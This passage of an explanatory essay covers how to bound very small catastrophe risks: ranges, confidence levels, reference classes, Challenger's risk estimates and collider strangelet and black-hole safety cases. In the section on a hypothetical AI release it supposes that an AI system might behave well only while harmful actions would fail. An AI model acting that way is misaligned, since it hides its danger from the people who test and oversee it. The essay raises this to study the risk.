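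Walley wanted a result that does not depend on how people classify the outcomes. If the developer distinguishes only "safe" from "catastrophe", a uniform prior gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 in 2,997 after the clean record. If she divides catastrophes into fires and poison leaks and again uses a uniform prior, the probability of catastrophe almost doubles, to 2 in 2,998, although she has learned nothing new. Walley's range is 0 to 0.00067 in both cases.

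The developer doesn't need a single figure when every probability in the range leads to the same decision. With s = 2, they all justify deployment as long as a catastrophe would be less than about 1,500 times as bad as a successful deployment would be good. If a catastrophe would be worse than that, the decision depends on which probability is used. A cautious regulator could then use the upper end of the range. But the upper end is 1 for a system with no relevant runs, so she would reject every untested machine, including one designed to replace a machine known to be dangerous.

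Giving a range also means defending two figures instead of one, and the upper figure halves if s is 1 instead of 2. Rougier has the more practical worry that explaining what such intervals mean to risk experts from many different fields would take too much effort.

### More confidence for higher stakes

The philosopher and economist Brian Hill would use ranges of different widths for different decisions. In *Confidence and Decision* (2013), he represents a person's beliefs as a series of ranges, each containing the last and held with more confidence. An engineer who has seen the 2,995 runs might be fairly confident that the risk of the real deployment is below 0.0003, more confident that it is below 0.001, and very confident only that it is below 0.01, because the simulator could have left something out.

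Under Hill's proposal, the more important a decision is, the more confidence the decision-maker needs in a judgement before she relies on it. When deciding whether to order spare parts for the deployment, she can use 0.0003. When deciding whether to go ahead with a deployment that could destroy a city, she should allow for everything up to 0.01, and in the cautious version of the theory she plans for the worst figure in that range. Her beliefs are the same in both cases. The regulators of Sizewell B did something similar when they relied on a failure rate of one in 1,000, which the evidence supported with more confidence than one in 10,000.

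Hill lets the decision-maker decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. This division of labour is attractive because experts can report how firmly they hold each judgement, and a government can decide how cautious to be on the public's behalf. A Bayesian would object that the engineer should use her predictive probability for every decision. Hill replies that this probability is a single average, which doesn't show how well supported it is.

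The proposal is least helpful for a final catastrophe. With stakes this high, the engineer should rely only on the judgements she holds with the most confidence. For an entirely new kind of machine, the only such judgement may be that the risk is somewhere between 0 and 1. Under the cautious version, she would then not deploy it, much as Taleb and colleagues would advise. In the asteroid example, where doing nothing could also lead to a final catastrophe, the cautious version would give her very little guidance unless she was highly confident about which risk was smaller.

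### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, reports likelihood and confidence separately. In its 2010 guidance, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. The guidance tells authors not to treat these levels as probabilities.

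A finding can be very likely even when confidence in it is not high. In 2021, the IPCC reported that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would very likely warm the Earth by between 2 and 5°C in the long run. It had high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. It gave no probability for an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic currents that help keep northern Europe warm, but reported medium confidence that this would not happen before 2100.

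If the developer of the simulated system used these scales, they would drop the 95% from the claim. They would call catastrophe in the real deployment "exceptionally unlikely", a term that covers both 1% and one in a billion and is much too coarse for most safety engineering. They would also have to state a level of confidence, based on how well the simulator has matched reality and whether independent experts accept it. A clean record from a simulator that nobody else has checked would hardly deserve more than "low" confidence, whether it contained 2,995 runs or three million.

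The IPCC lets governments decide how to use the two ratings. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), suggest applying Hill's theory to both. A city choosing trees for its parks could then plan for the range of warming in which scientists have medium confidence. For a sea wall protecting a nuclear power station, it would use only high-confidence findings, which usually give a wider range and so would require a higher wall.

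## How the choice of reference class changes the figure

Anyone who reports a frequency, a range or a confidence bound has first decided which cases to count. The logician John Venn showed in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, that this decision can reverse the answer. Suppose nine in ten English people who move to Madeira are worse off for it, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there are better off. Both statistics can be true if few people belong to both groups. A doctor advising an English patient with tuberculosis would then get opposite answers from the two statistics.

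*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) repeats a newer example about a rodeo. A thousand people attended, but only ten paid. Ten were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if we count him among everyone who attended, 10% among the Scouts, and 33% among the Canadians.

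### The narrowest class with adequate statistics

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* applies this rule to a neighbour's dachshund, Flint. Someone who knows what share of dogs and what share of dachshunds have fleas should use the figure for dachshunds to estimate the chance that Flint has them.

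The rule would be useless without the word "reliable", because the narrowest class that contains Flint contains only Flint, and the frequency of fleas in it is either 0 or 1. Likewise, the narrowest class that contains a developer's planned deployment contains only that deployment, and nobody will know the frequency of catastrophe in it until it is too late to use it.

People can also construct narrow classes that give almost any figure they like. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, describe a patient called Eric who has jaundice. About 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. But Eric also belongs to the class made up of himself and every jaundiced patient who does not have hepatitis. That class is narrower, and its excellent statistics show a hepatitis rate close to zero, but nobody would use it to diagnose Eric. Philosophers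 have tried to exclude such classes, for example by banning those defined by an "or", but Bacchus and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes have a figure only for two populations combined, which such a ban would exclude.

In *Objective Probability*, Kyburg (2013) improved Reichenbach's rule by using intervals. A narrower class replaces a broader one only if their intervals conflict, meaning that neither lies inside the other. Thorn gives the example of a person who knows that 25% of Californians have a university degree, but only that between 10% and 40% of southern Californians do. Because 25% lies inside that range, she can use it for someone from Los Angeles. If she learned that the southern figure was between 30% and 40%, she would have to use that range instead.

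Kyburg saw no need for a special kind of probability for events that happen only once. Every coin toss is unique in its time, place and exact motion, and every unique event also belongs to some class of events. If you want to know whether your friend Sam will be at home tonight, you can start from how often he goes to the cinema on weeknights. On this view even an unprecedented catastrophe has a probability, although it may be an interval as wide as 0 to 1.

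Kyburg's refinement has an awkward consequence in safety work. If a new type of reactor has never run, its interval is 0 to 1. This contains the interval for reactors in general, so the new type is assigned the record of the old ones. That is reasonable for a southern Californian, whom we have no reason to think unusual, but much less so for a machine that engineers designed to be different. Kyburg thought that we learn from experience which differences matter, and that this knowledge is objective, but an assessor of a new machine has the least experience of those differences.

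Overlapping classes cause more trouble. Bacchus and colleagues imagine Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. They suppose that 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease, and that nobody has a figure for people in both groups. Reichenbach would give no probability. According to Bacchus and colleagues, Kyburg's system gives the range from 0 to 1. Thorn thinks the range between the two figures can be a reasonable choice in such cases. For Fred, though, even 15% is probably too low, because each condition is likely to make the other more dangerous.

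Bacchus and colleagues conclude that we should use everything we know instead of looking for the one right reference class. The rodeo example supports this. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a Scout and a Canadian. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout, so he must have paid. We couldn't have learned this from any one of the three frequencies alone.

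### A problem for every interpretation of probability

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as frequentism, which defines probability by counting cases. Bayesians who think that credences should follow known frequencies must decide which frequencies to follow. People who believe in propensities must decide which features of a physical arrangement to hold fixed when they describe it.

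Hájek accepted that some versions of these theories avoid the problem. Subjectivists who require only that credences obey the rules of probability never have to choose a reference class. But he called such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probabilities should guide decisions. A manager's credences can be consistent even if he is almost certain, for no good reason, that his rocket is safe.

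Hájek also divided the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what an event's probability could be if it has a different value in each class. He thought this problem disappears once we see that all probabilities are conditional. "The probability that Alfred sneaked in" is incomplete, just as "the distance to Paris" is. The probability is 10% given only that he is a Scout, and 33% given only that he is Canadian. These statements don't conflict, and there is no further fact about what the probability "really" is.

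Hájek conceded that the epistemological problem of which of these conditional probabilities a person should act on remains. A steward at the rodeo gate can agree that every figure is correct for its class and still not know whether to stop Alfred.

Bayesians rightly advise conditioning on everything one knows, but hardly anyone has statistics for cases that match on every known fact. People therefore have to judge which facts matter, and two people with the same evidence can judge differently. Devanesan likewise argues that switching from propensities to credences does not solve the reference class problem, because we still need to understand which objective considerations should constrain our credences.

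Thorn is less pessimistic. He argues that people who call the problem decisive usually just describe it, and that Hájek's scepticism depends on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. He has a point about dogs and fleas, where most people agree on what to do. A catastrophe without precedent is harder, because the available classes overlap and nobody has data for the overlap.

### Many predictions and a single one

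Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks for anyone who makes thousands of predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will be readmitted. Both fit the records equally well in every group the hospital has checked, but they disagree about many individual patients.

The hospital can use the patients to whom model A gives a clearly higher probability than model B as a reference class. Suppose A's predictions for this group average 30% and B's average 10%. The hospital then checks how many of these patients came back. If 28% did, B's average was 18 points too low, and if 20% did, both models were wrong by ten points. Whatever the result, at least one model must be wrong by ten points or more. The hospital corrects that model, which also reduces its average squared error, and then looks for another group on which the models disagree. The squared error can't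 fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually end.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would be enough to correct two fairly accurate models so that, with 95% confidence, they agree to within five percentage points for 95% of patients.

The method doesn't help with a single case, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge. It works because the hospital can look up what happened to a large group of similar patients. If two models give different estimates for a deployment that has not happened and will not be repeated, there is no such group.

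The method is also too coarse for small risks. Two models would agree to within five points even if one estimated the risk of catastrophe at zero and the other at 4%. Under the same formula, requiring agreement to within 0.1 points in 99.9% of cases raises the number of cases needed from 34,000 to about 30 billion. Even then, the unprecedented deployment could be among the 0.1% of cases on which the models still disagree.

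### Two measuring instruments

Coverage is a share of the method's uses, so someone has to decide which uses to count, even though a statistician can calculate coverage from the method without comparing one reactor or rocket with another.

In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, David Cox (1958) gave an example now usually told with measuring instruments. A statistician takes a measurement with either a precise or an imprecise instrument, chosen by a coin flip, and knows which one she used. She wants to test whether the true value is zero, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. She could use a 5% test with each instrument, but she would detect more real effects by allowing a false-alarm rate of nearly 10% with the imprecise instrument and almost zero with the precise one, which keeps the average rate at 5%.

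Cox allowed that this might suit somebody who cares only about long-run error rates, though he doubted that this was a sensible aim. He thought it was "surely no good" for somebody who wants to know what her data show. If the measurement came from the imprecise instrument, it doesn't matter that the device might have chosen the other. Error Statistics' *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example* (2017) makes the same point with two scales, one always right and the other right half the time. A person who uses each equally often gets a correct reading three-quarters of the time overall, but that is no reason to be 75% confident in a reading from the bad scale.

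A developer could exploit the averaging by tossing a coin to decide how many simulated deployments to run, with 2,302 for heads and a million for tails. A system with a risk of 0.001 would pass the shorter test 10% of the time and the longer one practically never, so it would pass 5% of the time overall. If the coin lands heads and all 2,302 runs are clean, the developer can report 95% confidence that p is below 0.001. His claim is correct for the whole procedure, but any sensible regulator would say that he has 90% confidence.

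Cox proposed comparing a result only with possible results that match it in every respect that gives no information about the unknown quantity. The coin toss gives no information about p, so the regulator should count only the cases in which it landed heads. This applies Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes to a method's error rate. It also gives a reason to disregard a regulator's career-long error rate when she reviews one very dangerous machine.

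In Cox's example, though, the statistician knows how precise both instruments are. A regulator may know that a developer used a new simulator but not how often its results are wrong. She then knows which narrower class the result belongs to but has no error rate for that class.

### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a vehicle when Challenger broke up in January 1986. From those 24 flights alone, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk of losing a vehicle was below 11.7% per flight.

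NASA's estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, according to Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. To support that figure at 95% confidence from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 successes in a row, or more than 800 years of daily launches.

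A range safety officer had tried to get a better estimate by counting all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets. About 1 in 25 had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought this class too broad because it included the first few flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding and fixing mistakes. He suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets, and thought that special care over parts and inspection might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The Shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, so the chance that at least one would fail on a given flight was roughly double each of these figures.

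| Basis for the estimate | Risk of losing a Shuttle on one flight | Chance of 24 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| All solid-fuel rockets | 8% | 13% |
| Mature rockets | 4% | 38% |
| Mature rockets, with special care | 2% | 62% |
| Working engineers | 1% | 79% |
| NASA management | 0.001% | 99.98% |

The 24 successes do not rule out any of these figures at the usual 5% level. Those successes were only 1.3 times as likely under management's figure as under the engineers', but the loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

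NASA officials objected to the officer's count because the rockets in it had carried no crew. They wrote that since the Shuttle carried one, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also pointed out that they were inconsistent in refusing to use the historical record of rockets while appealing to the historical success of crewed flight.

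Engineers take more care when lives depend on a part, so it was fair to ask whether crewed rockets belong in a separate class. But Feynman had already allowed for special care, which improved his figure only from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. To get from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed to show that carrying a crew made a rocket a thousand times safer.

The same difficulty came up with the Shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running. A mission takes some 500 seconds, so one engine would fail 16 times in the equivalent of 500 missions, or 1 in 31. But 13 of the failures came in the first half of the running time, and counting only the second half gives 3 in 250, or 1 in 83. Feynman thought that engineers had apparently solved many of the problems. He guessed that there might be one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which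 gives 1 in 500 before adding the known faults. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000.

It is reasonable to discard old failures once engineers have fixed their cause. But anyone who discards them because the engine has changed should be equally willing to discard old successes, which also came from the earlier engine.

The figure also depends on what counts as a failure. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, and about two-thirds of the blade sets tested for longer than the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power had cracks. NASA came to argue that only a complete fracture counts, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

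Something similar happened with the rubber seals that failed on Challenger. Hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, in one case to a third of their radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not expected any erosion. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor. He thought the flights with erosion, which officials had counted as successes, were warnings.

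### Three bounds for one AI release

Consider a hypothetical developer who is about to release a new AI system. No earlier release has caused a catastrophe, and neither have any of the simulated deployments or the sessions in which people have used the developer's systems. The developer can calculate a 95% upper bound from each record:

| Cases without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound | The bound is a risk per |
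|---|---|---|
| 30 earlier releases | 9.5% | release |
| 2,995 simulated deployments | 0.1% | deployment |
| 1,000,000 user sessions | 0.0003% | session |

The highest figure is about 32,000 times the lowest, and the arithmetic behind each is correct. A developer who wants to reassure the public will be tempted to quote 0.0003%. A regulator can prevent this by deciding which cases to count before anyone sees the results.

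Part of the difference comes from the units. A risk of 0.0003% per session amounts to 3% for the whole release if people use the new system for 10,000 sessions, and to 95% if they use it for a million. The 95% figure is the same bound the developer would get from a single clean release, because a million clean sessions are a single clean trial of a million-session release.

The simulations at least concern whole deployments. However, the coming release will be real, so it falls outside that class, and the 0.1% applies to it only if the simulator is accurate enough. The 30 earlier releases were real, but they were probably weaker systems with different users.

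### When a million sessions are one trial

The bound of 0.0003% also assumes that the sessions are independent, and sessions with the same system have a lot in common. They might all depend on one safety filter, for instance. Suppose that each release has some probability q of shipping with a filter that has a dangerous flaw. If the flaw is present, each session has a probability r of ending in catastrophe, and if it is absent, no session does. The chance that n sessions all go well is then

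$$(1-q) + q(1-r)^n$$

As n increases, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change. If half of all releases have the flaw, at least half of all releases will produce a clean record, however many sessions people run. A million clean sessions can make the developer confident that the current filter is sound. But if the next release has a new filter, those sessions have tested only one draw from the relevant class, and the 95% upper bound on q, the share of releases with the flaw, is 95%.

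To learn about q, the developer needs records from releases with separately built filters. If the million sessions came from 30 such releases, and r is large enough that any flaw would have been detected, the bound on q is 9.5%, the same as the bound from counting releases.

Sometimes a condition has been the same in every past trial, so the record contains no trials of the alternative. The air temperature at Challenger's launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any previous launch. The commission found that cold had made the seals slower to close the gap. None of the 24 earlier flights had tested whether the Shuttle could fly safely in such cold. Similarly, a million AI sessions in which a person approved every action would include no trials of a release in which nobody does.

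### Evidence from before a catastrophe was possible

Some people who worry about AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, take this argument further. They distinguish the time before an AI system could kill everyone from the time after. People can test the system and learn from its mistakes only in the earlier period, but its safety matters most in the later one. On this view, the two periods belong to different reference classes, so a clean record from the first gives little or no support to a low risk figure for the second.

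The argument is clearly right about the catastrophe itself. A system that cannot cause a catastrophe will have a clean record however badly it is designed, so the record is no evidence of good design. If only two of the 30 earlier releases could have caused a catastrophe, the developer should count only those two, and the bound rises from 9.5% to 78%. If none of them could, the bound is 100%.

But if every difference put a system in a new class, no one could learn from experience. Each Shuttle flight was new in some way, and each operation is the first on that patient at that age. We ignore most such differences because we understand why they don't matter. So anyone using the before-and-after argument has to explain why the ability to cause a catastrophe would change the system's behaviour, or at least why earlier tests would have missed the danger.

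For AI, there are two fairly good reasons not to apply the old bound to a new, stronger system. A system's behaviour might depend on whether a harmful action would succeed, and then its good behaviour while it was weak would not carry over. Even if it doesn't, a stronger system might take actions that no weaker one was able to attempt. Neither possibility shows that a catastrophe is likely.

Even then, the earlier record is still useful. A developer can look for smaller harms that the system was able to cause, or for failed attempts at larger ones. Any she finds are evidence of danger, as the eroded seals were, even though no catastrophe followed. Finding none is weaker evidence of safety, because she also has to know that a dangerous system would have shown such signs at that stage. The transition may also be gradual, in which case systems that could do serious but limited damage would give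 some evidence about those that could do more.

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a similar gap. People had set off countless chemical explosions without igniting the atmosphere, but none was nearly as hot as a nuclear explosion, so the physicists could not count them as trials and had to rely on calculation.

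## Doubt about the argument behind a very small figure

A calculation can substitute for missing trials only if it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The chance that the report contains a mistake is probably far greater than one in a billion.

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A reader needs P(X), which also has to cover the case where the argument is unsound, or ¬A:

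$$P(X) = P(A) \times P(X \mid A) \;+\; P(\neg A) \times P(X \mid \neg A)$$

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe then happened, the probability that the argument had been flawed would be 99.9%. The same doubts hardly matter when the report's figure is large:

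| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 0 ("impossible") | 1 in a million |

The last row applies to Bethe's claim that a bomb could not possibly ignite the atmosphere, which was also the conclusion of an argument.

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | ¬A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound, is roughly the probability a reader would give the catastrophe without having seen the argument. An argument with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed can lower that probability by a factor of at most about 1,000, however small the figure it concludes with.

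One objection is that a mistake might just as easily have made the risk look too high. This matters for moderate risks, but a figure of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Another objection is that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the formula seems to imply that we shouldn't drop one. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world in some unknown way, so the two possibilities cancel out. That reply is weaker for an experiment where physicists can describe how the disaster would happen. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the probability in the example is still about one in ten million, or 100 times the report's figure.

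### How often scientific arguments fail

To estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues looked at the record of scientific mistakes. Biomedical journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract only some of the papers with serious flaws, so the rate of such flaws should be higher still. Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, although lives depended on it. In a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

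Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the calculation, the model and the theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a mistake in calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A second team can catch that kind of mistake. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's mistake was in the theory. He used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, and nobody at the time could have told him what he was missing, because radioactivity was still unknown.

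These rates come from very different reference classes, and many of the mistakes were harmless. For example, Kent's 2003 paper on collider risks mistakenly doubled one of the figures he was criticising. He corrected it in 2015, noting that the error made no material difference to his argument. If P(¬A) includes slips like this, P(X | ¬A) should be very small, because most slips don't change the conclusion. If P(¬A) includes only mistakes that would invalidate the case for safety, it should be well below the rates above. Combining the higher value of each will overstate the risk.

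### The Moon, the stars and a collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which would smash gold nuclei together about 200 billion times over ten years. Some people feared that the collisions might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet that came to rest on Earth would attract and absorb nuclei, growing perhaps until it had consumed the planet.

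*The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report. The revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, relies mainly on theory. Strange matter is probably unstable, and if it is stable, it almost certainly has a positive charge, which would make it harmless. Forming a cold lump of it in a hot collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Even with a model that they thought greatly overestimated strangelet production, Jaffe and colleagues put the probability that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 in 10³⁵.

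They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. If such collisions can make dangerous strangelets, one of them should have turned the Moon into strange matter by now.

Suppose each collision has a probability q of producing a dangerous strangelet. About 10²⁸ iron nuclei have hit iron in the lunar soil with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator. A strangelet made this way would be moving fast and would usually break up before it stopped, so Jaffe and colleagues reduced the count by a factor of a million, to 10²². The expected number of disasters on the Moon is then 10²² × q. Since the Moon is still there, they took this number to be no more than about 1, which makes q at most 10⁻²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a bound of 2 in 10¹¹. The bound is much weaker if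 fewer lunar collisions count as similar to RHIC's:

| Lunar collisions that count | Effective number | Bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²² | 2 in 10¹¹ |
| Gold hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |

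"Gold" here includes other nuclei of similar or greater weight. The row that most resembles RHIC gives no bound. Jaffe and colleagues took the lowest bound very seriously because they thought strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough to be a fair substitute for gold.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) considered a worse possibility. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could form almost at rest. The same process on the Moon would send the strangelet off at nearly the speed of light, and it would shatter. If strangelets form only in this way, the Moon's survival is no evidence about RHIC's safety.

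Dar and colleagues therefore turned to head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would eventually end up in the gas that forms a new star, then destroy that star in an explosion like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would notice if strangelets increased that number by more than half. This bounds the risk at 2 in 100 million over ten years of RHIC, or 2 in a million if a strangelet would take up to a billion years to consume the Earth.

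This bound holds only if strangelets survive collisions at up to a tenth of the speed of light and then last for millions of years. A strangelet that decayed within a second would vanish harmlessly in space but could still start growing on Earth. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that contact with hydrogen, the main gas in space, might make strangelets harmless, while heavier nuclei on Earth would make them grow. He also points out that all the lunar bounds fail if only collisions between two gold nuclei can produce dangerous strangelets.

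Jaffe and colleagues conceded that, under worst-case assumptions, there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. But they insisted that the assumptions needed to escape the bounds do not make a disaster more likely. In terms of the formula, they thought P(X | ¬A) was tiny too, because the theoretical reasons against a disaster would remain even if the argument from the Moon failed.

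### Kent's test for a bound

Kent mainly objected that nobody had measured how confident physicists should be in the assumptions. To show that a risk is below some value, he argued, the chance that any assumption behind the bound is wrong must also be below that value. A bound of 2 in 100 million therefore requires at least 99.999998% confidence in every assumption. Scientists ordinarily ignore ideas with a 1% chance of being right, and research would be much slower if they didn't. But when the Earth is at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming.

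This requirement is stricter than the formula implies. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that the assumptions behind the supernova bound are false, and that even if they are, the theoretical reasons would limit the risk to one in a million. The possibility of error then adds only 1 in 100 million to the risk. Kent agreed that theory and observation might be reassuring together even if neither was enough alone, but he warned that they are not independent. If physicists are wrong about what strange matter is like, they may also be wrong about how it behaves on the Moon.

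Kent also multiplied the bounds by the world population, then about six billion, which gives 120 expected deaths for a risk of 2 in 100 million and 60,000 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that this multiplication was "absurd". Kent replied that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that by the usual principles of risk analysis a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certain loss of the expected number.

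Kent tests a bound by supposing that the true risk equals it and asking whether one would still go ahead. If not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough. The test doesn't treat the bound as an estimate, and Kent stresses that the true risk might well be zero. He cites a British radiation rule that limits some risks to one in a million per year, typically for events that would kill fewer than ten people. By the same standard, the risk of killing everyone should be well below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, and below 1 in 10²² if future generations count.

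The test is sound for someone who has only the bound, but it treats the bound as certain. Kent observed in a note added in 2015 that, at the stated lunar bounds, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is one. The chance that none occurred would then be $e^{-1}$, or 37%, so these bounds hold with only 63% confidence. Bounds at 95% confidence would be three times as high.

The Brookhaven physicists withdrew their claims about what the bounds showed after Kent criticised their original report. They had written that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance", and that bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The revised version tightened the calculations by a factor of ten but offered no opinion on what risk would be acceptable. Kent later guessed at how the confusion arose. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon would have met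 about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of survival would be around $e^{-10{,}000}$. That tiny figure seems to show that RHIC is very safe, but if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have met only one dangerous strangelet on average, and its survival would be no surprise.

Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk were equal to their bound, running it for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Kent told them about the mistake in January 2000 but does not report any withdrawal. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation on the basis of the revised report, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

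In private discussions, some people told Kent that he had left out the benefits of the research. He partly agreed, but thought benefits could only justify a risk, not make it negligible. Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. The supernova bound, at 2 in a billion per year, would narrowly fail this test. Kent didn't see why one danger should excuse another that people could easily avoid. He wrote that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that everyone dies anyway.

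### A bound that better physics cannot lower

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Even if that chance were only 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were also 1 in 1,000, the possibility of error would add one in a million to the risk. This is 50 times the bound of 2 in 100 million and corresponds to 6,000 expected deaths. Tightening the bound to 2 in 10²⁰ would barely change the total. Only a lower chance of error, or a good reason to think the collider safe even if the argument fails, would reduce it much.

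A separate argument can do both. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, the main worry was black holes. Jaffe and colleagues had dismissed them at RHIC because gravity there would be too weak by a factor of about 10²², but under some theories with extra dimensions of space, the more powerful LHC might produce tiny ones. Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) gave three reasons not to worry:

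- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once.
- If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, without destroying it.
- If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than its natural lifetime or have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

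If each reason had a 1-in-100 chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. If a single misunderstanding about gravity would make all three wrong, that chance would still be 1 in 100.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, confirmed an earlier finding that the LHC was safe. By then, they could use data from RHIC, which had produced particles much as simple thermal models predicted. This was evidence that strangelets were unlikely to form at the LHC. The data filled a gap, because the supernova argument becomes much weaker as the energy rises. Dar and colleagues had calculated that the argument left a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller for gold-like nuclei at the LHC. On the same worst-case assumptions, that raises the bound to about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. Sokolov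 and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated the black-hole analysis at the energy of a still larger planned collider.

Ord and colleagues were not satisfied with the safety case for the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the safety argument is flawed, P(¬A), multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed, P(X | ¬A), must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume a probability that low without a substantive argument.

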